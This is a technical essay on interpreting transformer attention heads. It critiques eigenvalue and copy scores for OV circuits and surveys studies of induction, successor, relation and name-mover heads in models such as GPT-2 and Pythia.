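The numerator of the eigenvalue score is the sum of the eigenvalues, which for any $n \times n$ matrix equals the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The numerator is therefore $n$ times the average diagonal entry, and the score is positive exactly when that average is positive. Reporting that both are positive gives the same information twice. The score adds information only through its denominator, which shows how much of the head's spectrum points in the same direction.

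### All eigenvalues positive, and a token that loses

Because the trace is an average, it can hide tokens that the head treats quite differently. Elhage and colleagues warn of this themselves. A copying matrix must have positive eigenvalues, they write, but a matrix with positive eigenvalues may still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. A two-token table is enough to show it:

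$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trace is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 2 = 0$ and are 1 and 2. The eigenvalue score is therefore 1, the maximum. Yet attending to the second token adds 6 to the first token's logit and subtracts 1 from the second token's logit.

The eigenvectors explain how this happens. They are $(2, -1)$ for the eigenvalue 1 and $(3, -1)$ for the eigenvalue 2, and the angle between them is only about 8 degrees. The second token, $(0, 1)$, is the small difference between two much longer vectors:

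$$(0, 1) = 2\,(3, -1) - 3\,(2, -1)$$

The head doubles the first piece and leaves the second alone, so their first entries no longer cancel, and the result is $4\,(3,-1) - 3\,(2,-1) = (6, -1)$. The second entry couldn't be negative if the eigenvectors were perpendicular.

With only two tokens, centring happens to expose the problem, since the centred table has eigenvalues 0 and −1. A third token removes that safeguard. In the following table every column already sums to zero:

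| Output | Paris | France | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| France | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| the | −3 | −5 | 0 |

The nonzero eigenvalues are again 1 and 2, and the score is still 1. If the three tokens start out equally likely, full attention to "France" cuts the probability of "France" from a third to less than 0.1%. The problem can be much worse in larger tables, because for any list of eigenvalues and any list of diagonal entries with the same sum, some matrix has both. A head can therefore score 1 and still lower the logit of every token it attends to except one.

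Real, positive eigenvalues imply that a matrix is positive definite only if it is already known to be symmetric, and nothing in training forces an OV matrix to be symmetric. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) overlooks this condition. It infers from real, positive eigenvalues that the OV matrix must be symmetric and positive definite, which would make every diagonal entry positive.

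Averaging the table with its transpose makes it symmetric, but counting the signs of its eigenvalues still doesn't test for copying. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined the QK matrices of 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found that the symmetric part of every one had equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. He proved that this follows from the way a head multiplies two thin matrices together. An earlier observer had counted 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest in one GPT-2 head and linked them to the head's tendency to suppress itself, but about half is expected for any head. The proof concerns QK matrices, but $M$ is also a product of two thin factors, so the same algebra applies. Barring coincidences, the symmetric part of $M$ has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues whether or not the head copies. The sizes of the eigenvalues are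 still informative, because the eigenvalues add up to the trace of $M$.

Singular value decomposition also avoids the problem of non-perpendicular eigenvectors. It writes a matrix as a set of perpendicular input directions, each paired with an output direction and a strength. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) decomposes OV matrices in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, and converts singular vectors to tokens to see what each head handles. Because the strengths are never negative, they are the same for the identity matrix, which copies, and its negative, which suppresses. Telling whether a head copies or suppresses therefore requires comparing each input direction with its output direction. A list of tokens from only one side is compatible with either.

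Despite the counterexample, Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that a trained head copies, because such eigenvalues would be unlikely by chance and because the score matched what they saw in the weights. They describe what the score establishes as "copying on average".

### Vector lengths and shared embeddings

Each entry of $M$ is the dot product of a row of $W_U$ with the vector the head writes, so it depends on the row's length and direction. Suppose the head writes a vector that points exactly along the row for "Mary", which has length 1. Another token whose row has length 3 and lies at 60 degrees to that vector gets $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ times the boost, so it ranks above "Mary" even though its row is less aligned with the vector.

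In some models this effect is extreme. Arora reported in a forum comment that when GPT-2's token embeddings are multiplied by its embedding matrix, the top output is nearly always the input token itself. In GPT-Neo, an open model family from EleutherAI, the top output is always the token with the longest vector. A GPT-Neo head that passed embeddings along unchanged would get a copy score near zero for that reason alone.

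Whether length matters depends on the comparison. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) fixes one answer token with unembedding vector $u$ and writes a head's contribution to its logit from source position $j$ as

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, \|u\|^2\, c_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $c_j$ measures how much of the head's output points along $u$. The factor $\|u\|^2$ is the same for every head, so it cancels when one ranks heads on that answer. It does not cancel when one ranks tokens within a column, as the copy score does, or adds up diagonal entries across tokens.

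Dividing each entry by the lengths of its two token vectors corrects for vector length. The signs stay the same, and the result shows how well the head preserves a token's direction. But the corrected entry is no longer a logit change. The running model predicts tokens with long unembedding vectors more often, so removing length gives a better description of the head but a less accurate one of the model's predictions.

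Shared embeddings complicate the interpretation in another way. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that passes its input along copies automatically, and its diagonal consists of the squared lengths of the embeddings, which are all positive. In a model with separate matrices, the embedding of "Mary" need not point in the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", and a copying head has to translate between the two. This is why the eigenvalue test needs $W_E W_U$ in the middle of the product. The eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ alone show whether the head preserves directions in the residual stream, which is the same as copying tokens only if the embedding and unembedding line up.

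All these statistics also give a rare token as much weight as a common one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* corrects for a related problem when it compares heads. It collects residual-stream vectors from real data, finds the directions along which they vary most, and scales the OV matrix by the amount of variation in each direction. Without this step, two heads can look similar because of directions in which the data hardly varies. No comparable correction is standard for copying scores, but a simple one would be to weight each diagonal entry by the token's frequency.

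### A character-level model and its closing bracket

In 2026 a researcher trained a small transformer on Nietzsche's writings and searched it for a copying head. The model reads and predicts single characters and has six layers with four heads each. One head in the last layer had the highest eigenvalue score of the 24, at 0.615, and the next highest was 0.35.

The researcher then wanted to know which characters the head copies, and tried the eigenvectors first. Each eigenvector mixes all the characters, so there was no single length to divide out, and long vectors dominated the results. The diagonal has one entry per character, and there the correction is easy. After dividing by the embedding and unembedding lengths, the researcher found that the copying signal got sharper and that the quotation mark had the largest entry, 0.594. (One could also rescale the rows and columns of the table first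 and take eigenvectors afterwards, so the lengths alone didn't force the change of method. The mixing of characters would remain.)

The diagonal also contains an exception. Attending to a closing bracket lowers the logit of a closing bracket, although attending to an opening bracket raises the logit of another opening bracket. Like the counterexample, this trained head has a clearly positive score but suppresses a token it attends to. Off the diagonal, attending to an opening bracket raises the closing bracket's logit by 0.556, which looks like a rule for completing pairs.

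The researcher used a few hand-written prompts to test both explanations that had looked plausible from the OV table. If the head handled quotations, it should attend to quotation marks that still need a partner, but it attended to whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the current character. For brackets, the head attended to the most recent one, whether or not that bracket was already closed. In "A (B (C) D", the unclosed bracket got less attention than the closed one. The researcher notes that the prompts were few and not a systematic sample, but they were enough to rule out both explanations.

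### Testing the head on random tokens

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came after it, and copies that token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied these heads in 34 transformers, many of them with MLPs. Eigenvalue analysis is much more complicated in large models with MLPs, so the researchers defined induction heads by their behaviour on random text.

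Their copying test runs as follows. The researchers generate a sequence of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and run the model on it. They multiply the head's output by the unembedding to get its direct effect on the logits, subtract the mean, and set every negative value to zero, which keeps only the increases. They then compare the increase for the attended token, $u$, with the total increase for all tokens in the sample, $U$. The paper gives the range of this ratio as 0 to 0.5, which fits

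$$r = \frac{u}{u + U}$$

because $U$ includes $u$. They stretch the result to run from −1 to 1 and average it over ten sequences.

The copying test measures the OV side of a head. A separate test measures the QK side by repeating the 25 random tokens four times and recording how much attention each token pays to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a simple copying head can look like an induction head just by attending to words that would plausibly come next.

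Olsson and colleagues found that the behavioural copying test correlated well with the eigenvalue score across the heads of small attention-only models. This supports both measures, but only in models where both are easy to compute, and the behavioural test is most needed in the other models.

This test discards decreases, so a head that suppresses the attended token scores −1, as does a head that promotes unrelated tokens in the sample. A score of −1 therefore doesn't mean what it does for eigenvalues. The test also compares only the tokens in the sample. If attending to "Mary" raises "Mary" a little and "Maria" a lot, the head still scores close to 1 unless "Maria" is among the other 24 tokens, which is very unlikely.

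The result also depends on where the head attends. Induction heads tend to attend to the first token when they find no match. Olsson and colleagues put a special start token at the front of the sequence for the QK test but left it out of the copying test by mistake. They note that some heads get unusually low scores without it. Random text is also unusual input for a language model. Work cited by the Transformer Circuits Thread found that heads can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a narrow dataset.

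The behavioural definition is easy to apply to other people's models. Tom Lieberum used it on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo for a comment published with the paper, and found candidate induction heads mostly from the middle layers onward. One example was L21H20 in GPT-2 XL. On a passage with a repeated paragraph, this head attended from virtually every token in the repetition to the token after that token's first occurrence.

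### Swapping the attended word

Every test so far is based on reading a head's output as logits. A head can look like a copier on these tests even if the copied signal isn't what drives the model's behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) separates the question of whether a head copies from whether the copied signal drives behaviour, in a study of heads that push the prediction toward a name that occurs twice in a sentence. One of them, L5H9, has a decoded copying score of 0.674 and attends substantially to the positions of the repeated name.

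Those numbers don't show whether the head copies the name or only responds to some name occurring twice. To test this, the researchers replace only the value vector at the name's first occurrence with that of a different name, leaving the second occurrence and the candidate answers unchanged. The head's contribution should follow the new name if it copies, and stay the same if it only detects repetition. The paper uses this swap and a second experiment, which replaces the heads' outputs, as causal evidence that these heads copy. It treats the decoded 0.674 as independent support.

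## Heads that promote related tokens

When a head attends to one token and promotes a different one, the two are usually related. The promoted token may be another spelling of the same word, a pronoun that fits the word, or a fact about it. These heads fall between those that copy exactly and those that don't copy.

| Link | Attended token | Promoted token |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant | "water" | "Water" |
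| Rest of a split word | " Ralph", seen from "R" | "alph" |
| Shared gender or number | "Anna" | "she" |
| Next in a sequence | "Monday" | "Tuesday" |
| Category | "tiger" | "animal" |
| Linked fact | "Bulgaria" | "Sofia" |

The " Ralph" example comes from Elhage and colleagues' toy models, and the weekdays come from *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023). The other pairs come from Elhelo and Geva's *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024). They read "water" to "Water" from a trained head, and the rest come from lists they used to test heads.

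In the first two rows, the head passes on the attended word, and the output looks like a different word only because of the tokenizer. Some heads do the same for word fragments. When one head in Pythia 6.9B attends to "inhib", it promotes "inhibition" most and "inhib" second. A head that goes from "Anna" to "she" passes on the gender and number but drops the name. The last three rows are different because nothing in the spelling or grammar of "Bulgaria" points to "Sofia". That link has to come from the model's weights, either the head's own matrices or the embeddings it reads.

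### Copying raises relatives too

A head can promote a related token without having learned any relation. Related tokens have similar vectors, as the " aunt" example from the Calvin University notebook showed, so a head that writes out exactly what it reads also raises the attended token's relatives. Anyone who saw " uncle" near the top of such a head's " aunt" column could easily conclude that the head maps aunts to uncles. (The by-product also runs in reverse, since a head that lowers the attended token, such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small, lowers its relatives as well.)

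A small example shows which tests this fools. Let the first two coordinates of each embedding mark the nation and the last two mark whether the token is a country or a capital:

$$\text{France} = (1,0,1,0),\quad \text{Paris} = (1,0,0,1),\quad \text{Japan} = (0,1,1,0),\quad \text{Tokyo} = (0,1,0,1)$$

The unembedding is the transpose of the embedding, as in GPT-2. One head is a copying head, with $W_{OV}$ equal to the identity. The other, a capital head, maps $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ to $(x_1, x_2, 0, x_3 + x_4)$. It keeps the nation and marks every token as a capital, so it writes the vector for "Paris" whether it attends to "France" or to "Paris".

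| Output | Copier, "France" column | Capital head, "France" column | Copier, "Paris" column | Capital head, "Paris" column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the copier attends to "France", it ranks "Paris" joint second. If the vocabulary also held thousands of unrelated tokens with entries near zero, "Paris" would stay in the top three, so both heads would pass a test that only checks whether the capital is among the top ten outputs. The eigenvalue score doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 1 for both heads, before and after centring.

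The capital head and the copier differ in how they rank the related token against the attended one. The capital head raises "Paris" above "France" by 1, and the copier does the opposite. The copy score with $k = 1$ reflects this difference. It is 100% for the copier and 50% for the capital head, which fails on both countries. Long unembedding vectors can distort this ranking too, so it is worth correcting for their length here.

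Comparing the effect in both directions also helps distinguish a copier from a head that promotes related tokens. With a shared embedding matrix, the copier's table is symmetric, so attending to "France" raises "Paris" exactly as much as attending to "Paris" raises "France". For the capital head, these two entries are 2 and 1. On a real head, one should subtract row means as well as column means before comparing entries, because centring only the columns destroys the symmetry. The check doesn't help with relations that run both ways, such as antonyms.

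In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, there is no reason to expect even a pure copier to be symmetric. The better baseline is a reference copier, the table $W_U W_E$ with no head in the middle. Only the amount by which the head outscores this table on the same list of pairs counts as evidence of a learned relation.

### Heads that count

Gould and colleagues tested whether heads promote the next item in an ordered sequence. They collected tokens from eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words, "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. For each token, they computed its column of the head's table, starting from the effective embedding, which is the token's representation after the first MLP layer with no information from other tokens. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" has the largest entry among all the days,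 including "Monday". A pure copier fails because it gives "Monday" the largest entry. A successor head succeeds on more than half of the tokens.

The attended token is one of the tokens compared, so a head that mostly repeats its input scores close to zero. The test leaves out tokens outside the sequence, however, and a head that raised "the" above "Tuesday" on every weekday could still pass.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They then examined L12H0, the head with the highest successor score in Pythia-1.4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a vector from a small number of learned directions, to find the parts of the effective embedding that this head depends on. For numbers, the most important direction was usually shared by numbers with the same last digit. When they passed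 the direction for a last digit through the OV matrix, the head promoted numbers whose last digit was one higher.

These directions carry over to other sequences. Gould and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from number tokens, and it gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 tokens from the other seven sequences. For example, it classified both "February" and "second" as 2. Subtracting the direction for 5 from the input "fifth" and adding the direction for 7 made the head promote "eighth" over the other ordinals. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

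Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed because the head favours later members of a sequence over earlier ones. On "third", for example, it promotes "seventh" more than "first". Similarity alone is unlikely to produce this bias. The bias does not appear when Gould and colleagues pass the last-digit directions through the head by themselves, so the head must also use other information about the number, which they did not identify.

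On ordinary text, the head does more than promote successors. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 random passages of 512 tokens and replaced the head's direct effect with its average. Of the prediction error that the head had been preventing, 38.2% came from cases where the right answer was the successor of a token it attended to, and 28.7% fitted none of their categories. The rest included acronyms, where the head attends to "Defense" and helps complete "OSD". Copying was negligible in the cases where L12H0 helped the correct token more than any other head did.

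### Scoring every head against lists of pairs

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, extends this kind of test to any relation that pairs of tokens can express. It starts from a list $D_R$ of pairs $(s, t)$ for a relation $R$, such as (Bulgaria, Sofia) and (Chile, Santiago) for country to capital. With attended tokens in the columns of $M$ (Elhelo and Geva put them in the rows), a head's relation score is

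$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\,\#\{(s,t) \in D_R : M_{ts} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of column } s\}$$

The copy score is the special case in which every token is paired with itself. The suppression score is instead based on whether $t$ is among the lowest entries of the column.

The lists cover 20 relations in four groups: algorithmic (such as a word and its first letter), factual, linguistic (such as an adjective and its comparative) and translation. They include only pairs in which both words are single tokens. The six models were GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. The embeddings were first passed through the first MLP layer in every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where the results were better without this step.

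The cut-offs were looser for relations than for copying. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2 models, a copied token had to rank first in its column, while a related token had to rank in the top ten. For Llama-3.1, whose vocabulary is more than twice as large, the limits were the top 3 and the top 25. A head "implements" a relation if its score is at least 15%. For the country-to-capital relation in Pythia, that means five of the 32 capitals.

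That is a low bar, and Elhelo and Geva were aware that similar embeddings might be enough to clear it. They therefore scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as each layer's real OV matrices. In five of the six models, no random matrix cleared the bar. In GPT-2 XL, 5 did, compared with 250 of its 1,200 trained heads. This shows that trained heads differ from noise, but it doesn't rule out that a head could clear the bar just by copying, because a random matrix scrambles the embedding and loses the similarity between "France" and "Paris". The relevant comparison is with a matrix that leaves the embedding unchanged, which they did not report.

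Some of the MAPS results are what one would expect if the worry were justified. An earlier study of GPT-2 medium identified a group of heads that move names or colours. All of them passed the MAPS test for copying names, and many also passed the tests for copying in general, country to capital, country to language, and year to following year. The heads that passed all five tests may perform all five operations. But a good copier in a model with shared embeddings might also pass them all, because a year's near neighbours include the next year and a country's may include its capital.

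The confound can't explain every score, though. The top country-to-capital score in GPT-2 XL is 0.98. A head that only copies could reach that score only if nearly every capital on the list were among the ten tokens nearest to its country, which seems unlikely. The labels are most doubtful for heads that score a little above 15%.

#### Do the scores describe the running model?

Elhelo and Geva first compared the scores computed from the weights with the heads' outputs on real prompts. They gave the model sentences such as "This is a document about England", converted each head's output at the last word into logits, and counted how often the related token was among the top $k$. When they forced each head's attention onto the last word in Llama-3.1 8B, this count correlated with the score at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations.

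Agreement was often lower when the heads could attend normally. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45, while the correlation for country to capital fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. Agreement can fall because the prompt affects whether a head attends to the relevant token. For example, L8H11 in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88, but it promoted the name in only 23% of cases on the document prompt, compared with 92% on a prompt that listed names repeated twice. The table correctly described what the head promotes when it attends to a name, but the prompt determined whether it attended to the name.

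For each relation, they also ranked heads by score, set the outputs of the top ones to zero at the last position of the prompt, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen other heads, repeating this five times.

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without relation heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
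| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Pythia 12B, year to following year | 56 | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

These heads clearly matter for most of these tasks, but two details limit what else one can conclude. First, the experiment could remove any head with a score above zero. In the capital task for Pythia 12B, that meant 75 heads, of which only 31 pass the 15% bar. Second, removing those 75 heads barely changed accuracy on two other tasks (89% before, 90% after), but Elhelo and Geva chose those tasks to share few heads with the one under test. In Pythia 6.9B, no task met their criteria as a control for copying.

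This experiment also can't show whether a head learned a relation or promotes related tokens as a by-product of copying. If a copying head happens to promote "Paris" whenever it attends to "France", removing it will hurt the model's answers about capitals, just as removing a head that learned to map countries to capitals would.

#### Finding relations nobody listed

A list of relations finds only what its compilers thought of. For the rest, Elhelo and Geva measure how strongly a head acts on each token by the ratio

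$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}\, e_t \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding. They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratio, collect the top five outputs for each, and ask GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to describe any pattern. Taking the largest entries of $M$ directly would favour tokens with long vectors, and all the entries might come from one column. The two approaches pick out almost entirely different pairs.

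GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads tested in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers and lower in the first and last layers. One Pythia head promotes "months" for "weeks" and "year" for "months". Another links "periodontal" to "dental" and "retinal" to "eye". A GPT-2 XL head connects "Jedi" with "lightsaber".

Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o on whether a pattern existed for 80% of them. In most of the disagreements (87%), GPT-4o reported a pattern that the students couldn't see. These cases make up about 17% of the sample. Subtracting this from the 62% leaves around 45% of heads with a pattern that a person would recognise.

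Elhelo and Geva list several limits of MAPS. It covers only the OV side, so it doesn't show where a head attends. It can't express idioms or anything to do with position. Heads in early layers score poorly, perhaps because they compute features for later layers rather than promote tokens. MAPS also leaves out bias terms, which are constants that some models add to a head's values and outputs.

### A category head beside a copying head

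Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, found two heads in one layer that handle the same word differently. Their model, DCPythia-6.9B, is a version of Pythia in which heads can use one another's attention weights. They traced its computation on a prompt that says Michelle has a burger, Helen a papaya and Carol a cannon, and ends with "Michelle owns a kind of". The right answer is "food", so some head has to attend to "burger" and promote its category.

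Xiao and colleagues identified L16H11 with an attribution method, which estimates how much each head's output contributed to the answer. To see what the head does with other words, they passed tokens through the first MLP and the head's OV matrix and read the top ten outputs. They concluded that L16H11 turns an object into its category. Two other heads in the same layer, L16H2 and L16H17, did not produce categories, and L16H2 tends to copy instead.

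On its own, L16H11 attended most to "cannon". L16H2 and L16H17 attended to the burger, and the model combined their attention weights with L16H11's OV matrix. A gate controlled by the final "of" also reduced the copying head's weight on "burger", which makes sense because repeating "burger" would be the wrong answer.

This comparison comes close to the missing control for similarity. Both heads read the same embeddings and write through the same unembedding. If the other head promoted "food" only because its vector resembles the one for "burger", the copying head should promote it too, but Xiao and colleagues report that it does not. However, they judged this from lists of ten tokens and give no success rate over a set of objects.

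### Relations that only the text supplies

The relations so far are all fixed in the weights. A sentence can also state a relation that is new to the model, and the table $M$ has no entry for it. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that pick up such relations in InternLM2-1.8B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They took 1,000 paragraphs annotated with seven types of relation, such as "used for" and "part of", and replaced each entity with a capital letter. If a paragraph said that "T" is used for "C", they tested whether a head that attends to "T" promotes "C".

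Ren and colleagues' measure works on running text. At each position, they keep only heads that attend to the first term of the relation at least 2.2 times as strongly as to anything else. They count only increases above the mean, as in Olsson and colleagues' copying test, but they measure these in probabilities and over the tokens that have appeared so far. The relation index is the second term's share of the total increase. Each of the seven relations had between 5 and 15 heads with a high index. For subjects and objects of verbs, where they kept the original words, the highest indexes were near 0.3. When they replaced the second term with an arbitrary token, the tenth in the text, the index stayed below 0.1.

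Swapping entities for letters removes any link between the words themselves, but it may reintroduce the similarity problem. Because capital letters resemble one another, a head that copies "T" will probably also raise "C" and "B" a little, and in a sentence with three lettered entities, each of the others would account for a fair share of the index. The tenth token is usually not a letter, so it doesn't control for this, but a letter from the same paragraph with no stated relation to "T" would. The index also doesn't require the second term to exceed the first, so a head can score well while mainly copying.

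Ren and colleagues also studied when these heads form. They trained a 20-layer model from scratch and saved it every 200 steps. Some heads' relation indexes started to climb after roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps, about when the model began to work out the rule behind a few labelled examples in its prompt. From this they infer that the heads are crucial to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Their evidence is that the two appeared at the same time, but much else also changes in a model during its first 2,000 steps.

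### Training a model not to repeat itself

Olsson and colleagues similarly proposed that induction heads support in-context learning in general, not only the literal repetition of an earlier sequence. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models of about one billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally. For the other, called Hapax, they ignored the prediction error on any token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier repeat in the same context. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal.

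The Hapax model became much worse at repetition, with accuracy 66% lower than the ordinary model's on sequences of random tokens shown twice. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% for attending to the token after an earlier match, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Of the ten heads that attended this way most strongly, six lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

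The results differed for tasks whose answer is missing from the prompt. Sahin and colleagues used 34 of them, including country to capital and word translation, each presented through a few worked examples. Both models developed the ability to do these tasks at about the same point in training. Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. When none of the examples contained the target answer, so that copying a label couldn't help, it did better on 26 of 28.

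Sahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that ignored tokens predictable from a near match, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This discarded 52.5% of the tokens. The stricter model beat the ordinary one on only 7 of 24 tasks, and on 16 of 26 when the examples did not include answers. They point out that the stricter filter also removes useful text unrelated to copying, which makes the weaker result hard to interpret.

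The experiment weakens the case that exact induction has to come first. It is less informative about copying heads in general, because Hapax training doesn't penalise a head for promoting a single word that occurred earlier. The first token of any repeated sequence still counted towards the loss.

Sahin and colleagues report that "concept heads" still formed in the Hapax model. The idea comes from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025). According to Sahin and colleagues' summary of that paper, models contain separate circuits for concept induction, which matter more than the circuits for exact induction in loose copying tasks such as translation. A concept head would attend to the word that comes next in an earlier passage and copy its meaning, which the model can then express in another language.

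### Is copying a concept still copying?

When a model reads "cat" in an English sentence and then writes "chat" in a French one, a head that attends to "cat" might translate the word, or it might pass on the concept and leave the choice of word to other parts of the network. The OV matrix gives a reason to expect the second, because what a head writes about a source token doesn't depend on the destination. A head that promoted "chat" most strongly when attending to "cat" would also promote French words in English sentences, unless its QK circuit kept it from attending there. A head that promotes "cat", "chat" and "gato" together can be useful in English, French and Spanish.

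In the table, such a head looks like a copier that also promotes many other tokens, and strict tests will miss it. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about a dozen tokens for a word like "please", counting versions with capitals or leading spaces and the German "Bitte". MAPS counts a token as copied in these models only if it is among the three tokens the head promotes most, so a head that raised all the variants equally would often fail. Under this rule, Llama-3.1 70B has only one copying head but 14 that copy names, perhaps because a name has fewer variants competing for the top three places.

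A copying head must raise the attended token relative to most other tokens. A concept head meets that condition as long as it raises "cat" itself, even if it raises "chat" as much. A head that regularly raises a related token more than the attended one, as a successor head does, is not a copying head. There is no sharp line between concept heads and successor heads, because a head like the capital head in the toy example copies the nation but replaces the label "country" with "capital". Gould and colleagues found something similar in the inputs to successor heads, where a token's position in its sequence is largely separate from which sequence it belongs to. Going from "Monday" to "Tuesday" changes the position but keeps the sequence, days of the week.

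When describing the information a head preserves, it makes sense to specify whether that is the exact token, the concept or only the gender. For claims about the next token, it is useful to report how often the attended token ranks first in its column and how often a particular related token ranks above it. A single copying score omits the second figure, and a MAPS score omits both.

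## Later-layer heads that copy the token they attend to

The full OV circuit $M$ treats a head's output as if it went straight to the unembedding. This is closest to the truth at the end of a network. After a layer-0 head in GPT-2 small writes to the residual stream, 132 later heads and twelve MLPs can read the result and act on it. After a layer-10 head writes, only twelve heads and two MLPs remain, and after a layer-11 head only one MLP does. The later the head, the more of its influence on the prediction is likely to be its direct effect, which $M$ describes. (The input side has the opposite problem, because a late head reads a vector that many layers have already changed.)

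Elhage and colleagues measured how much direct effects matter in a two-layer attention-only model. They recorded the attention weights in a first run and froze them in all later runs. In the second run they removed the heads' outputs, so that only the current token's embedding reached the logits, but they saved what each head would have written. In the third run they added the saved outputs. Because each head had read only bare embeddings, this run included every path through one head and no path through two. A further run added the paths in which a second-layer head moves what a first-layer head wrote.

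These chains reduced the prediction error only slightly. Single heads accounted for most of the reduction, and second-layer heads contributed more than first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues expected chains to matter more in larger models.

### How an induction head finds the token to copy

Freezing the attention weights hides the first layer's influence on where second-layer heads attend, and induction heads depend on that influence. In the text "vintage cars … vintage", an induction head at the second "vintage" attends to "cars" and raises the logit for "cars". The token "cars" alone doesn't show that the head should attend there, so the head needs information from the first layer that "vintage" came before it.

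In the two-layer model, a first-layer head supplies this information. It attends mainly to the previous token, so at "cars" it writes a vector that depends on "vintage". When an induction head computes its key at "cars", the key therefore contains a trace of "vintage", which matches the query from the second "vintage". Substituting the first head's output into the attention score gives a term proportional to

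$$t_i^{\top}\, K\, t_{j-1}, \qquad K = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

where $i$ is the destination, $j$ is the source, and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the OV matrix of the previous-token head. $K$ is another vocabulary-by-vocabulary table. Its rows are the current token, and its columns are the token just before the source. If its diagonal entries are large, the head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token.

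An induction head therefore needs two tables of the same type. $K$ has to match a token with itself, and $M$ has to copy the attended token. Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalue score of both tables for every head in their model, and the induction heads all had extremely high scores on both.

They first noticed these heads because the heads read strongly from the previous-token head, so they considered whether this result was circular. But they had measured that reading with a matrix norm, which is equally large for a table that matches tokens and for one that avoids matches, and which gives no information about the sign of the OV eigenvalues. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times.

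This mechanism makes an induction head more selective than the copying heads of a one-layer model, because the head uses what followed the current token earlier in the text, not what tends to follow it in general.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found induction heads in the middle layers. They ran the model on 100 random tokens repeated once, and L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads that attended most to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. Both also raised the logit of the attended token. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, however, the induction heads instead work with heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token to pass the position of the repeated name's first occurrence to later heads.

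Wang and colleagues established this by replacing the outputs of these heads with outputs from other sentences. Changing the position of the first "John" damaged the answer at least 88% as much as tampering with the later heads directly. Changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much damage. $M$ correctly describes L5H5's effect on the logits for repeated text, but the head doesn't help with this task through that effect.

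### Name movers in GPT-2 small

The heads that do supply the name are in later layers. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. To complete a sentence, the model can find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. The experiments on this last step combine evidence from running the model with a test based on the weights.

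To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching, which measures a head's effect along chosen routes through the network. To test whether a head affects the logits without help from other heads, they take these steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with all heads frozen at their recorded outputs, except the head under test, which gets its output from the version with unrelated names.
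3. Recompute the MLPs and the layer normalisation, read off the new logits, and compare the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" with the original.

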